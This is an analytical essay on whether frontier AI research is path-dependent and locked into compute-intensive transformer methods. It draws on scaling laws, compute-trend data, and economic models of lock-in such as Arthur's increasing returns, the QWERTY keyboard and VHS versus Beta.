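# Is Frontier AI Research Locked Into Compute-Intensive Methods? The Evidence and How to Read It

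## What the lock-in claim says about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the research that produces them. Most of that research now follows the compute-intensive path, in which companies train very large neural networks and improve them mainly by adding computing power. Some writers think the field is locked in, meaning that early accidents and later investment keep researchers on a path they might otherwise leave. Others think researchers stay because nothing else works as well, or because any method that reached the same results would need about as much computing power. All of them can agree on what laboratories do today, but they disagree about why, and so about what would happen if the approach began to produce smaller gains.

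### Training, compute and scaling laws

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. During training, a language model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Backpropagation then calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but the total over many users is large. "Reasoning" models use more computation per answer because they generate long intermediate steps first.

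Training and running a model both use compute, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The totals in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* cover initial training and later fine-tuning. When a developer doesn't publish a figure, the dataset's compilers estimate one, for instance from the chips used and the hours they ran. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

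Most large language models are transformers. The core operation of a transformer, attention, compares every item in a text with the others, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, the older design for language, process text step by step and carry forward a memory of fixed size, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But an LSTM must take these steps in order, while a transformer can process all positions of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips (GPUs) because they are good at parallel work. Some newer recurrent designs reduce this limitation, and hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones.

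What makes the compute-intensive path attractive to plan around is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the resources spent on it. In its simplest form:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the model's error when it predicts text it has not seen, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are numbers fitted to past training runs. The example values E = 1.7, a = 1 and b = 0.15, with C in units of 10^21 FLOP, are chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any real model. With these values, one unit of compute gives an error of 2.70, ten units give 2.41, a hundred give 2.20 and a thousand give 2.05. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29 percent of the remaining error above E. The error keeps falling, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the one before.

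A scaling law describes one method. Another method has its own a, b and perhaps E. If a better algorithm reduced a by 10% in this example, researchers could reach the same error with about half the compute, which they would call a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Much of the argument over lock-in is about how well neglected methods would perform at frontier scale, and researchers can't infer that from the transformer's curve, however well it fits.

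### How concentrated the field is, and what it has gained

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) give a philosophical version of the worry in *Should attention be all we need?*, which criticises what they call unification in machine learning. They describe two waves. Around 2015, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, largely displaced other general-purpose methods in vision and language research. Transformers then replaced the specialised networks that had dominated each of those fields. When the paper was written, transformers held the top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark and led in speech recognition and most language tasks.

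The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a factor of about 10,000 among the top five models, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. The highest estimate for a single model that Our World in Data reported in December 2026 is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the top seven models come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. This ranking is incomplete because about half of the 1,102 notable models in the underlying database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

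*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop behind these numbers. Access to compute makes it possible to build better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Research groups without industrial compute can still study small or efficient models, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge results at the frontier. The loop entrenches firms rather than a method, since a rich laboratory could in principle spend its compute on something other than a transformer. It still affects methods indirectly, because few people outside those firms can test an alternative at the scale where the comparison matters.

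Compute-intensive methods have produced large gains. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record. The September trend line predicted a top score of about 168 for that week. High scores do not establish how useful the systems are. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

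Epoch AI says of what drives progress that "the story is dominated by scale." Scale may well be the largest factor, but how laboratories use it also matters. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute for the whole period since 2020, yet the pace of capability gains on the index more than doubled partway through, when laboratories changed how they trained models and let them use more compute on each answer.

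### Four things that might be locked in

"Stuck on the current path" can refer to the network design, the way networks learn, the habit of improving them by adding compute, or the chips. One of these can change while the others stay the same.

| Level | Current practice | A possible alternative | What could stay the same after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Recurrent or hybrid model | Gradient descent, reliance on scale, GPUs |
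| Learning method | Backpropagation with gradient descent | Learning rules that use only local information; Bayesian methods | Reliance on scale, perhaps the chips |
| Reliance on scale | More compute for each generation | Methods that gain little from extra compute but need little | Existing chips and much of the software |
| Hardware | GPUs and similar parallel chips | Chips built for event-driven networks | Reliance on scale |

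If every laboratory adopted hybrid models next year, that would be strong evidence against lock-in to the transformer but almost no evidence about lock-in to scale.

The levels do interact, as some history in Fishman and Hancox-Li's paper shows, although they use it to make a separate point about how little modern networks draw on biology. Real neurons fire only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed artificial "spiking" networks that work this way since the 1990s. These networks use much less energy, but they never caught on, in large part because they run badly on standard hardware, so here the chips constrain the architecture. Real neurons also have branches that transform each input before the cell adds the inputs up. Copying that would often take a change to one line of code, so the difficulty of switching cannot explain why researchers have mostly not bothered. Fishman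 and Hancox-Li's explanation is that researchers care about what works and not much about biological realism.

In the 1980s, backpropagation competed with the Boltzmann machine, whose learning rule uses only information local to each neuron and is closer to biology. Researchers adopted backpropagation because it trained networks far more efficiently. Developers later built the standard software libraries around it, which Fishman and Hancox-Li describe as engines for backpropagation. A method that researchers first chose for its performance can therefore still become locked in later, when it is harder to replace.

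### Lock-in, preference and necessity

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on its own earlier events and not only on present conditions. Lock-in is a narrower idea. It describes a state that persists because leaving it costs too much or needs coordination, even if another option would have been as good or better. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, uses a stricter definition, reserving the word for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. It also separates material lock-in, which comes from long-lived and expensive infrastructure, from cognitive and institutional lock-in, in which a dominant design shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. For example, cheap access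 to unusual chips would do little for a student who has learned only one way to build a model.

Lock-in usually results from increasing returns, where a method becomes more attractive as more people use it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies this idea to current AI, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur and on Sara Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. On this account, models, agent frameworks, developer tools, benchmarks and engineering skills reinforce one another and can keep AI on its current path even when the alternatives are not fundamentally inferior.

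According to the preference explanation, by contrast, researchers use compute-intensive methods because these perform best, and would leave them if something better appeared. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that this pragmatic attitude of pursuing whatever works empirically is common in the field, but they doubt that it is as pragmatic as it sounds. Defenders of the preference explanation rely on facts like Epoch AI's observation that more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. Epoch AI takes no side there on whether another method could have done as well.

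The necessity explanation is the stronger claim that any method able to reach the same results would need comparable compute. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that, over the history of AI, general methods able to exploit growing computation had ended up beating methods built on human knowledge. That record directly supports the preference explanation, but it supports necessity only if we also assume that untried methods would follow the same pattern.

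Schön and colleagues deny that frontier AI has to be compute-intensive. They write that the trade-off between performance and environmental impact reflects industry priorities, not technical constraint, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model performed competitively with others in its class on a fraction of the compute. The example supports their claim less than they suggest, because DeepSeek's models are themselves large transformers trained by gradient descent. The models show that a laboratory can obtain a large compute-equivalent gain without abandoning that approach, and a laboratory with more compute can use the same gain to go further. Whether a different approach could match them on little compute remains open.

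The explanations can also all be true, each at a different level. AI researchers might rely on scale because it is necessary, use gradient descent because they prefer it, and use current chips because they are locked into them.

### The argument from switching costs and an arbitrary start

Fishman and Hancox-Li give the most compact argument that the field is path dependent. It has two premises.

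One reason given for lock-in is that switching away from neural networks is extremely difficult. People have put enormous amounts of time into TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard software libraries for building them. Researchers have also refined their skills and intuitions for working with neural networks, and have published far more findings about them than about any other subject in machine learning. Someone who tries another paradigm lacks these advantages. Each new model takes more work to build without comparable software, and a lack of intuition makes ideas scarce and implementation frustrating. The effort is also unlikely to be rewarded without an active field around it.

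The other premise is that the field's direction is in many senses arbitrary, the result of hardware lotteries, ever more available compute, and norms that push researchers towards record scores on flawed metrics. The paper cites metric learning, a branch of machine learning that teaches a system to judge how similar two items are. A decade of apparent advances there shrank to very little once researchers accounted for increased compute; those proposing new methods had tuned them on large budgets and left the older baselines untuned. The paper also cites computer vision, where part of the transformer's success came from engineering improvements that other networks can use. When researchers added some of these to convolutional networks, the older design for images, those networks became competitive with transformers on large image datasets.

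Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that machine learning, like almost all social communities, is extremely path dependent, because its direction is arbitrary and switching to other methods is hard. They add that every research field has to divide its effort between exploiting what it knows and exploring what it does not, and that each decision to exploit makes the next one easier. A researcher who develops a Bayesian rival to neural networks for classifying images takes the ordinary risk that the idea fails, and also works with worse tools and fewer colleagues. A poor result is therefore weak evidence against the idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to learn whether the alternatives are better would be to invest similar amounts of time and energy in them.

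The premise that switching costs are high is hard to dispute, but the premise that the original choice was arbitrary is weaker. The vision case suggests that the choice between two architectures depended partly on circumstance, but both are deep networks trained by backpropagation, so it doesn't show that the choice of learning method was arbitrary. The metric-learning case arguably supports the opposite view. If compute produced the gains all along, a preference for compute looks well founded, and the mistake was to credit the new methods. Steadily cheaper computing is also a present condition that would favour compute-hungry methods from almost any starting point, so it is not obviously a historical accident in the way that an early standard or a lucky grant would be.

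The lock-in argument also leaves aside problems that arise specifically because models are large or trained on large amounts of data. It therefore bears on architecture and learning method, and only indirectly on the reliance on scale, which is the subject of most of the public debate. Nor does it establish that the field has settled on something inferior, since by its own reasoning nobody knows that yet.

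### Lock-in as a risk that grows in steps

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, make a more cautious claim. They ask how far AI has moved through a three-step process described in the economics of path dependence. First, a powerful but in some ways flawed design gains momentum among researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and policymakers. Second, people explore a narrower range of ideas, which creates the risk of lock-in. Third, they may come to regret the design once its drawbacks are fully clear. The examples from other fields are the combustion engine and the light-water nuclear reactor, which early military demand established even though it suited civilian use less well.

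In their account, two kinds of force drive the narrowing. The first is economies of scale, which make a widely used design cheaper to develop and more attractive to adopt, and draw in complements such as skills, data and compatible chips. The second is a social dilemma. Whoever maintains an alternative bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits from having a fallback, so too few people do it. The dilemma affects even researchers who see the field narrowing and wish it were not.

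The lock-in story can be partly right. Klinger and colleagues used publication records to test its first two steps, momentum and narrowing, but did not test regret. They named brittleness in unfamiliar situations, energy use and biased outputs as possible sources of future regret. Momentum and narrowing would also occur if the dominant design were simply the best one available, since people abandon worse options too. The outcome would be lock-in only if people came to want an alternative and could not easily switch to it.

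### Why forecasters need to know

Many forecasts of AI progress extend trends in compute and investment. Epoch AI, for example, has projected how many notable models will exceed given compute thresholds through 2030, based on assumptions about spending on the largest training run and the number of models per year. Such a count tracks capability only while capable models need a lot of compute, because it leaves out any frontier model trained with less than the threshold.

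Epoch AI's dashboard shows the main trends continuing through 2030, but its other work identifies limits that could slow them. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier developers would reach around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for frontier training runs, so if both rates held, the largest run's share of new capacity would double every year. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI notes that this could end within a few years, with annual capital spending on AI already approaching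 $1 trillion.

In the worked example above, reducible error falls by about 21 percent a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and by 13 percent if it grows 2.5-fold. Both forecasts assume that a and b stay fixed, and the three explanations differ on whether they would.

If preference is right, researchers who see returns falling should move quickly to whatever now works better, and capability could keep rising after the compute trend breaks. If lock-in is right, they would keep adding compute for some time despite the falling returns, and progress would slow even though a better option existed. Progress might jump later, once an outsider or a coordinated effort overcame the barriers to switching. If necessity is right, progress would slow with no such jump, because the alternatives researchers tried would need as much compute as existing methods.

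These responses may be hard to tell apart in practice. When laboratories turned to reasoning models in late 2024, they changed their training recipes within months, which suggests the field is free to change its methods. But they kept the transformer, gradient descent and the GPU, and continued to buy more compute.

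## Formal models of how a research field can converge too early

A field can settle on the worse of two methods even if everyone in it chooses sensibly. Economists have used small mathematical models to work out when this happens. The best known is in W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), where people choose one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it.

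### Arthur's model with two kinds of adopter

An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), lays out the steps. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time and make a permanent choice on arrival. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. They know each technology's current payoff exactly, and it depends on how many people have already adopted that technology, not on how many will adopt it later.

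The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a version with numbers. People who prefer A get 10 + 0.1n from A and 8 + 0.1n from B, where n is the number of earlier adoptions of that technology. For people who prefer B, the 10 and the 8 are swapped. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each adopter, with equal probability. But a taste is worth only 2 points and every adoption adds 0.1, so a lead of 20 cancels it. Once A is more than 20 ahead, people who prefer B also choose A, and from then on the lead can only grow. On average, it takes about 440 adopters for one technology to get that far ahead, and each is equally likely to win.

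An observer who knew all the tastes and payoffs still couldn't predict the winner, because it depends on who happened to arrive first. When returns diminish, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, so the order of arrival has no lasting effect and market shares settle at a level the observer could have calculated. This version of the model does not yet show a field choosing badly, because although half the adopters end up with their second choice, neither technology is better for everyone.

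### One kind of adopter and a slow starter

For that, Arthur needed a second version, in which all adopters are alike. Technology A gives a return of 10 + 0.1n and technology B gives 4 + 0.3n, so B starts lower but improves three times as fast with each adoption. The totals below show what all adopters so far would have received if they had all chosen the same technology.

| Earlier adoptions | A pays the next adopter | B pays the next adopter | Total so far, all on A | Total so far, all on B |
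|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 343.5 | 250.5 |
| 61 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 793 | 793 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 | 1,495 | 1,885 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, since nobody has tried B, and also takes A. Every later adopter has a stronger reason to do the same. B would have given each newcomer a higher payoff after 30 adoptions and a higher total after 61, but nobody ever tries it. Over 100 adopters, the group's total payoff is 390 lower than if everyone had chosen B.

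Arthur's slow-starter example shows that a field can get stuck without any arbitrary event if people judge methods by their current performance. This matters for Fishman and Hancox-Li's argument, which rests partly on an arbitrary start. The example also makes the preference explanation harder to test, because each adopter picks whatever performs best at the time and would truthfully say so if asked.

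### Adoptions and payoffs in AI research

In AI, an adoption would be a project that builds on a method, such as training a recurrent model rather than a transformer. The payoff would be what the project brings its team in accuracy, publications or revenue, after costs. The starting values of 10 and 4 stand for how well each method works before anyone has refined it. The slopes stand for how much each project helps the next one through better code, trained people, known tricks and chips designed for the method.

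Adopters in Arthur's model can never switch, whereas a researcher can try something else with the next project. But after 100 projects on A, the next project yields 20 with A and 4 with the alternative, so a researcher who is free to switch still has reason to stay with A. This would be true even if A stopped improving, because it would continue to yield 20.

A more serious difference is that in Arthur's model, work on one technology does not improve the other. In AI it often does, as when researchers made convolutional networks competitive by adding improvements first made for transformers. Suppose that every project on A also raised B's payoff by 0.2, two thirds of what a project on B itself would add. Then B would catch up after 60 projects on A, even if nobody had used B, and people would start switching to it on their own. If the spillover were below 0.1, B would never catch up.

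The model therefore implies that if Arthur's trap exists in AI, it is more likely to involve the learning method than the architecture. A recurrent model can share a transformer's software, training method and much of its hardware, so most lessons from transformers should carry over, and lock-in to the transformer should be fairly weak. Much less would carry over to a method that doesn't use backpropagation, so lock-in to backpropagation could be stronger.

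### Foresight and sponsors

Liebowitz and Margolis made the main criticism of this reasoning in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They pointed out that Arthur never says how much of the payoff table his adopters can see. If adopters can see all of it, the bad outcome is hard to explain.

On one reading of the table, everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt the same option, as with a shared standard. Adopters who expect more than 30 users will then see that B is better, and Liebowitz and Margolis show that everyone choosing B is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating from it. But with these payoffs, everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium. If 100 people each expect the others to pick A, each gets about 20 by joining them or about 4 by choosing B alone. Knowing the table therefore leads people to B only if they also expect one another to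 choose it. Arthur's 1989 paper found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse.

On the other reading, which is Arthur's own, payoffs depend only on earlier adopters. Everyone would then prefer to adopt last, so Liebowitz and Margolis ask how either technology ever gets started. They answer that someone who owns B can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. Because B creates more value in the end, its owner can afford to outbid A's. By their calculation, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on 100 adopters, and A's owner up to 1,450. These figures differ somewhat from the sums in the table above, but the ranking is the same.

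The subsidy can be small if it comes early. If nobody has adopted either method, B's owner has to make up a gap of 6 for the first user, 5.7 for the second and so on, until B is worth 10 without help after 20 adoptions. That costs 63 in total, against a gain of 390. Once 100 people have adopted A, the owner has to subsidise 54 users at a cost of about 435, even if A's backers do nothing in response. By then, moving newcomers to B raises the total payoff only if more than 161 of them are still to come. A field could therefore be right to stay with A even if it was wrong to start with it, which is why Liebowitz and Margolis separate outcomes that people merely regret from errors they could have corrected.

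Defenders of Arthur reply that nobody has the payoff table for a new technique. Puffert cites Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Arthur's approach applies where people form expectations from limited information, and Paul David, who had argued earlier that lock-in can happen before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. Adopters and suppliers may both believe that A will always be ahead. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that lock-in can happen this way but deny that it is inefficient in any meaningful sense, since no one at the time knew better.

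In AI, researchers can predict much more about the established method than about its rivals. Scaling laws let laboratories forecast fairly well how much the next large transformer will gain from more compute. No such curve exists for a method that nobody has trained at scale, so planners can at best guess at its gains. A sponsor would have to fund the alternative before anyone had run the many projects needed to measure how quickly it improves with compute.

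Sponsors also need a way to get their money back. Arthur assumed technologies open to everyone, and explicitly excluded patented techniques and trade secrets. Published AI methods largely fit his assumption. A company that paid dozens of groups to develop a rival to backpropagation could not easily charge the thousands who later used it. Companies can still profit indirectly from products that go with a method, but this has mostly helped the incumbent method. Klinger and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor popular open-source packages for deep learning. They list the fit between AI techniques and the companies' own data and infrastructure among the likely motives.

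A large laboratory can also act as its own sponsor. If it expects to run 100 projects on B, it bears the early losses but keeps the later gains, and it can keep what it learns secret. With Arthur's payoffs, its total payoff would fall as much as 93 behind that of a similar laboratory working on A, and would catch up only at the 61st project. A rich company could survive that shortfall if it were confident about how quickly B's payoffs would rise. Some investors are now making a similar bet by backing firms built around alternative methods.

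### Why researchers may neglect the alternatives

Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, models how researchers choose which technology to improve, rather than how people choose which to adopt, as Arthur does. A scientist divides time between a technology already in use and one that nobody can sell yet, such as electric cars when petrol was cheap. Improving the current technology earns money at once, but an improvement to the unused one earns money only if demand shifts to that technology before a rival improves on the scientist's work. Rivals can build on that work without paying for it.

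Let p be the chance that the unused technology takes over and v the chance that a rival gets there first. If the scientist's chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent (an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic), Acemoglu's condition gives the share s that goes to the unused technology:

s/(1 − s) = [p(1 − v) / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − v))]²

When p and v are both 0.5, the scientist spends about 4 percent of the time on the unused technology. A planner who also counted the value of later improvements, each adding 20 percent to quality, would choose 11 percent. If v rises to 0.9, the scientist's share drops to 0.2 percent while the planner's rises to 12 percent. An individual scientist gains less from preparing for a change of direction when the field moves faster. In AI, p might be the chance that chips or electricity run short and demand grows for methods that need little compute.

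In Acemoglu's fuller model, research has too little diversity only if such shifts are frequent enough and later inventors don't pay earlier ones. He also suggests that researchers with unusual skills or beliefs, or who care about things other than money, will partly correct the problem by working on the alternative anyway.

The result depends on how the model is built. In *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, Kortum (2012) wrote a simpler version in which the market splits its research between the two technologies, while the planner would put everything into the unused one. The market still does too little research on the unused technology, but its research is more diverse than the planner's. Kortum also doubts that fear of being overtaken keeps researchers away from a neglected technology. Researchers working on one learn from each other, so more of them would probably attract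 others, and the main obstacle may be that too few work on it to begin with. This explanation is closer to Fishman and Hancox-Li's complaint that outsiders lack an active field around them.

Crowding can distort research even when every inventor receives the full value of the invention. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, give an example with two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on it together solve it with probability 1/2, so the second researcher adds little. Over two periods, the expected total is 2.5 if both start on the more valuable problem and about 2.55 if they split up. Yet each researcher prefers the more valuable problem, because an equal share of its prize is better than the whole of the smaller one. The loss here is only about 2 percent, but it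 can be larger. If the lesser problem were worth 1.9, both researchers would still choose the more valuable one, for an expected first-period total of 1.5, when splitting up would yield 1.84.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's larger model without reallocation, where researchers stay on one problem, the loss reaches about 20 percent at worst. They argue that it can be much larger when researchers move between problems over time. Their result depends on some wasted duplication, and they acknowledge that putting everyone on the best problem first could be optimal if researchers could switch freely and never duplicated effort. They also assume that everyone knows what each problem is worth, which poorly describes untested AI methods.

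Racing also biases research towards quick results. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race towards easy, less valuable discoveries, and that patents and prizes may not correct this. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a treatment worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has already met part of the need. Finding the vaccine first gives a total value of 13, and finding the treatment first gives 11, but the treatment is quicker to find. As more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of making the second discovery and cares more about making the first, so they turn to the treatment.

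Bryan and colleagues then fitted the model to drug development in the first half of 2020. They estimate that a planner would have had 74 percent more firms working on Covid-19 vaccines. Most of that gap arose because firms capture only part of a vaccine's social value, and less of it came from racing. An analogous AI laboratory would scale up a known recipe for its next release when a slower redesign would be worth more. If the analogy holds, a frontier with two laboratories would pursue more long-shot projects than one with ten, which complicates the usual worry that concentration narrows research.

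Crowding and racing can make a field too concentrated without locking it in. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers working on the same problem hinder each other, unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, who help each other. If the popular problem lost its value, the researchers would move to other problems, at some cost. In the racing model, firms turn to the harder project as soon as someone finishes the easy one. Such a field would look narrow in any given year but still change direction quickly.

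### Exploring and exploiting

These choices all involve a trade-off between exploring new methods and exploiting known ones. Suppose the known method yields 10 units of value per project, and an untested one yields either 16, with probability one quarter, or 4. The untested method averages 7, so a researcher with only one project should use the known one. But suppose a single trial reveals the new method's true yield. The trial produces 3 units less on average than the known method would, but it adds an average of 1.5 to every later project, because researchers can keep the new method if it is better and go back if it is not. A researcher planning more than three projects, including the trial, should therefore try the new method.

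A research community runs thousands of projects, so it should try many such methods. But whoever runs the trial bears the loss of 3, while everyone else shares the benefit. One trial is also rarely enough in AI, where a new method may need years of refinement before researchers can judge its potential. If the trial took 30 projects, it would be worth running only for a group that expected to carry out more than 90 in all.

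Robin Cowan's 1991 model, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise, combines this problem with Arthur's. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its quality, so the one people try first gains on both counts. The field can then settle on the worse technology. However, a community that has tested the alternatives properly should stop and use the winner. It converges too early only if it stops while another trial would still be worth running.

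### From a possible trap to an actual one

Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, so finding them does not prove that history decided the outcome. Arthur's second model illustrates why they are not sufficient. If the first user's payoff from B were 12 instead of 4, both technologies would still improve with use, but everyone would choose B whatever had happened before. Page adds that history can matter at every step and still not affect where a process ends up. The popularity of particular AI methods might depend on last year's papers even if the field would eventually settle on the same methods whatever its history.

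The models prove that lock-in is possible under stated assumptions, but they don't show that those assumptions hold in AI. For Arthur's trap to hold there, methods would have to improve with use, their lessons would have to stay mostly separate, and the neglected method would have to improve faster. There would also have to be nobody who both knew this and could profit from acting on it. Likewise, Bryan and Williams (2021) say in *Innovation*, a review of the economics of research, that theory alone can't establish whether markets encourage too much innovation or too little. They add that it is hard to find evidence of what inventors would have done under different incentives.

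## Criteria for telling lock-in from preference

Formal models can't show whether a real field is locked in, so economists and management scholars have proposed criteria for judging actual cases. They developed these criteria by studying typewriters, video recorders and nuclear reactors. The criteria differ on what counts as lock-in, and frontier AI easily meets some of them but barely meets others.

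### David's three conditions

The best-known criteria come from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a short history of the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's typebars jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging the letters to reduce jams. Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout.

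QWERTY had little hold on the market at first. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and inventors already knew how to build typewriters without typebars. Some typebar-free machines had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. From then on, three conditions held. Typewriters and typists' skills had to match, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Returns were increasing, because each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made QWERTY training more useful to typists. Investment was also "quasi-irreversible", because a typist who had learned one layout could not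 easily learn another.

Puffert finds the same conditions in railways. The engineer George Stephenson built early lines to the width of the coal tramways he already knew, although most engineers have since favoured wider track. His width has outlasted all the original equipment because new track has to fit existing trains and the neighbouring railway's track.

Frontier AI plainly meets David's conditions. Chips, software and skills have to fit together, tools improve as more people use them, and a data centre is hard to turn into anything else. But the field would also meet these conditions if it had chosen the best method available. Because they explain only why a choice lasts, they are more useful for ruling out lock-in than for establishing it.

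David's history also suggests that we can find where a system is stuck by seeing which part the others adapt to. By the 1890s the cost of retraining the country's typists was rising, while typewriter makers could change a layout cheaply. The makers therefore adapted their machines to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main firms that built machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY. In AI, if engineers keep designing models to suit existing chips, the chips are probably more expensive to change than the models. If chip designers keep working to suit existing models and software, those are probably more expensive to change than the chips.

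### How the QWERTY case weakened

David went further, saying that competition had settled on "the wrong system". The alternative was a layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Apple advertised in the 1980s that people could type 20 to 40 percent faster with the layout.

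Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that claims of a dramatic advantage for the Dvorak keyboard rested on dubious experiments. The experiments they trusted more suggested that retraining typists could never recover its cost, and the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most.

Whether this is a case of lock-in or preference depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose retraining takes a typist 100 hours. If the new layout saves 30 percent of typing time, the typist recovers those hours after about 330 hours of typing, or roughly two months of full-time work. If it saves 4 percent, recovery takes 2,500 hours, which is well over a year. An employer whose typists tend to leave within a year would be right not to retrain them, and lock-in wouldn't be needed to explain that decision.

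It is less clear how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other layouts themselves, but they gave no evidence that makers did so in the years that mattered, and Puffert notes that they never addressed David's point about independent typing instruction. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes that QWERTY won by accident, finding that it and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY and German QWERTZ, were highly efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their own settings. That would make the early choice reasonable, though a layout suited to typewriters with jamming typebars could still be a poor one for a computer.

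Anyone who claims that AI has neglected a better method has to say how much better it is, because switching would mean rewriting the field's software. Matching transformers with 3 percent less compute would not justify that work, but matching them with 90 percent less almost certainly would.

The Dvorak analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the lock-in side. Researchers could test the layout fairly because it was finished in 1932, and a typist trained on it today gets its full benefit. An AI method improves as people work on it, so no single test is as fair to it.

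### Inferior, knowable, remediable

Liebowitz and Margolis sort claims of path dependence into three degrees by whether the outcome was inferior, whether anyone could have known that, and whether anyone could have done something about it. They illustrate the degrees with the contest between the VHS and Beta video recorder formats.

If VHS and Beta were equally good and VHS won by luck, this is first-degree path dependence, in which history affected the outcome but nobody lost anything. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways early buyers couldn't have foreseen, it is second-degree. People may regret the choice, but it wasn't a mistake given what they knew. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error. For example, most buyers may have preferred Beta but wrongly believed the others wanted VHS, or everyone may now know switching would be worth the cost and still not switch.

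Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, define lock-in as requiring a better alternative that people know about and that would not be expensive to adopt. They count the cost of organising a joint switch along with the other costs, and if it is too high, they conclude that people are right to stay where they are. In their view, only third-degree cases amount to a market failure, and their criteria make such cases hard to find.

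The high switching costs that Fishman and Hancox-Li describe in machine learning would count against lock-in under that definition, but they count as evidence for it under the more usual one, in which switching costs keep people from switching. Some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from using different definitions, and more evidence would not resolve that part.

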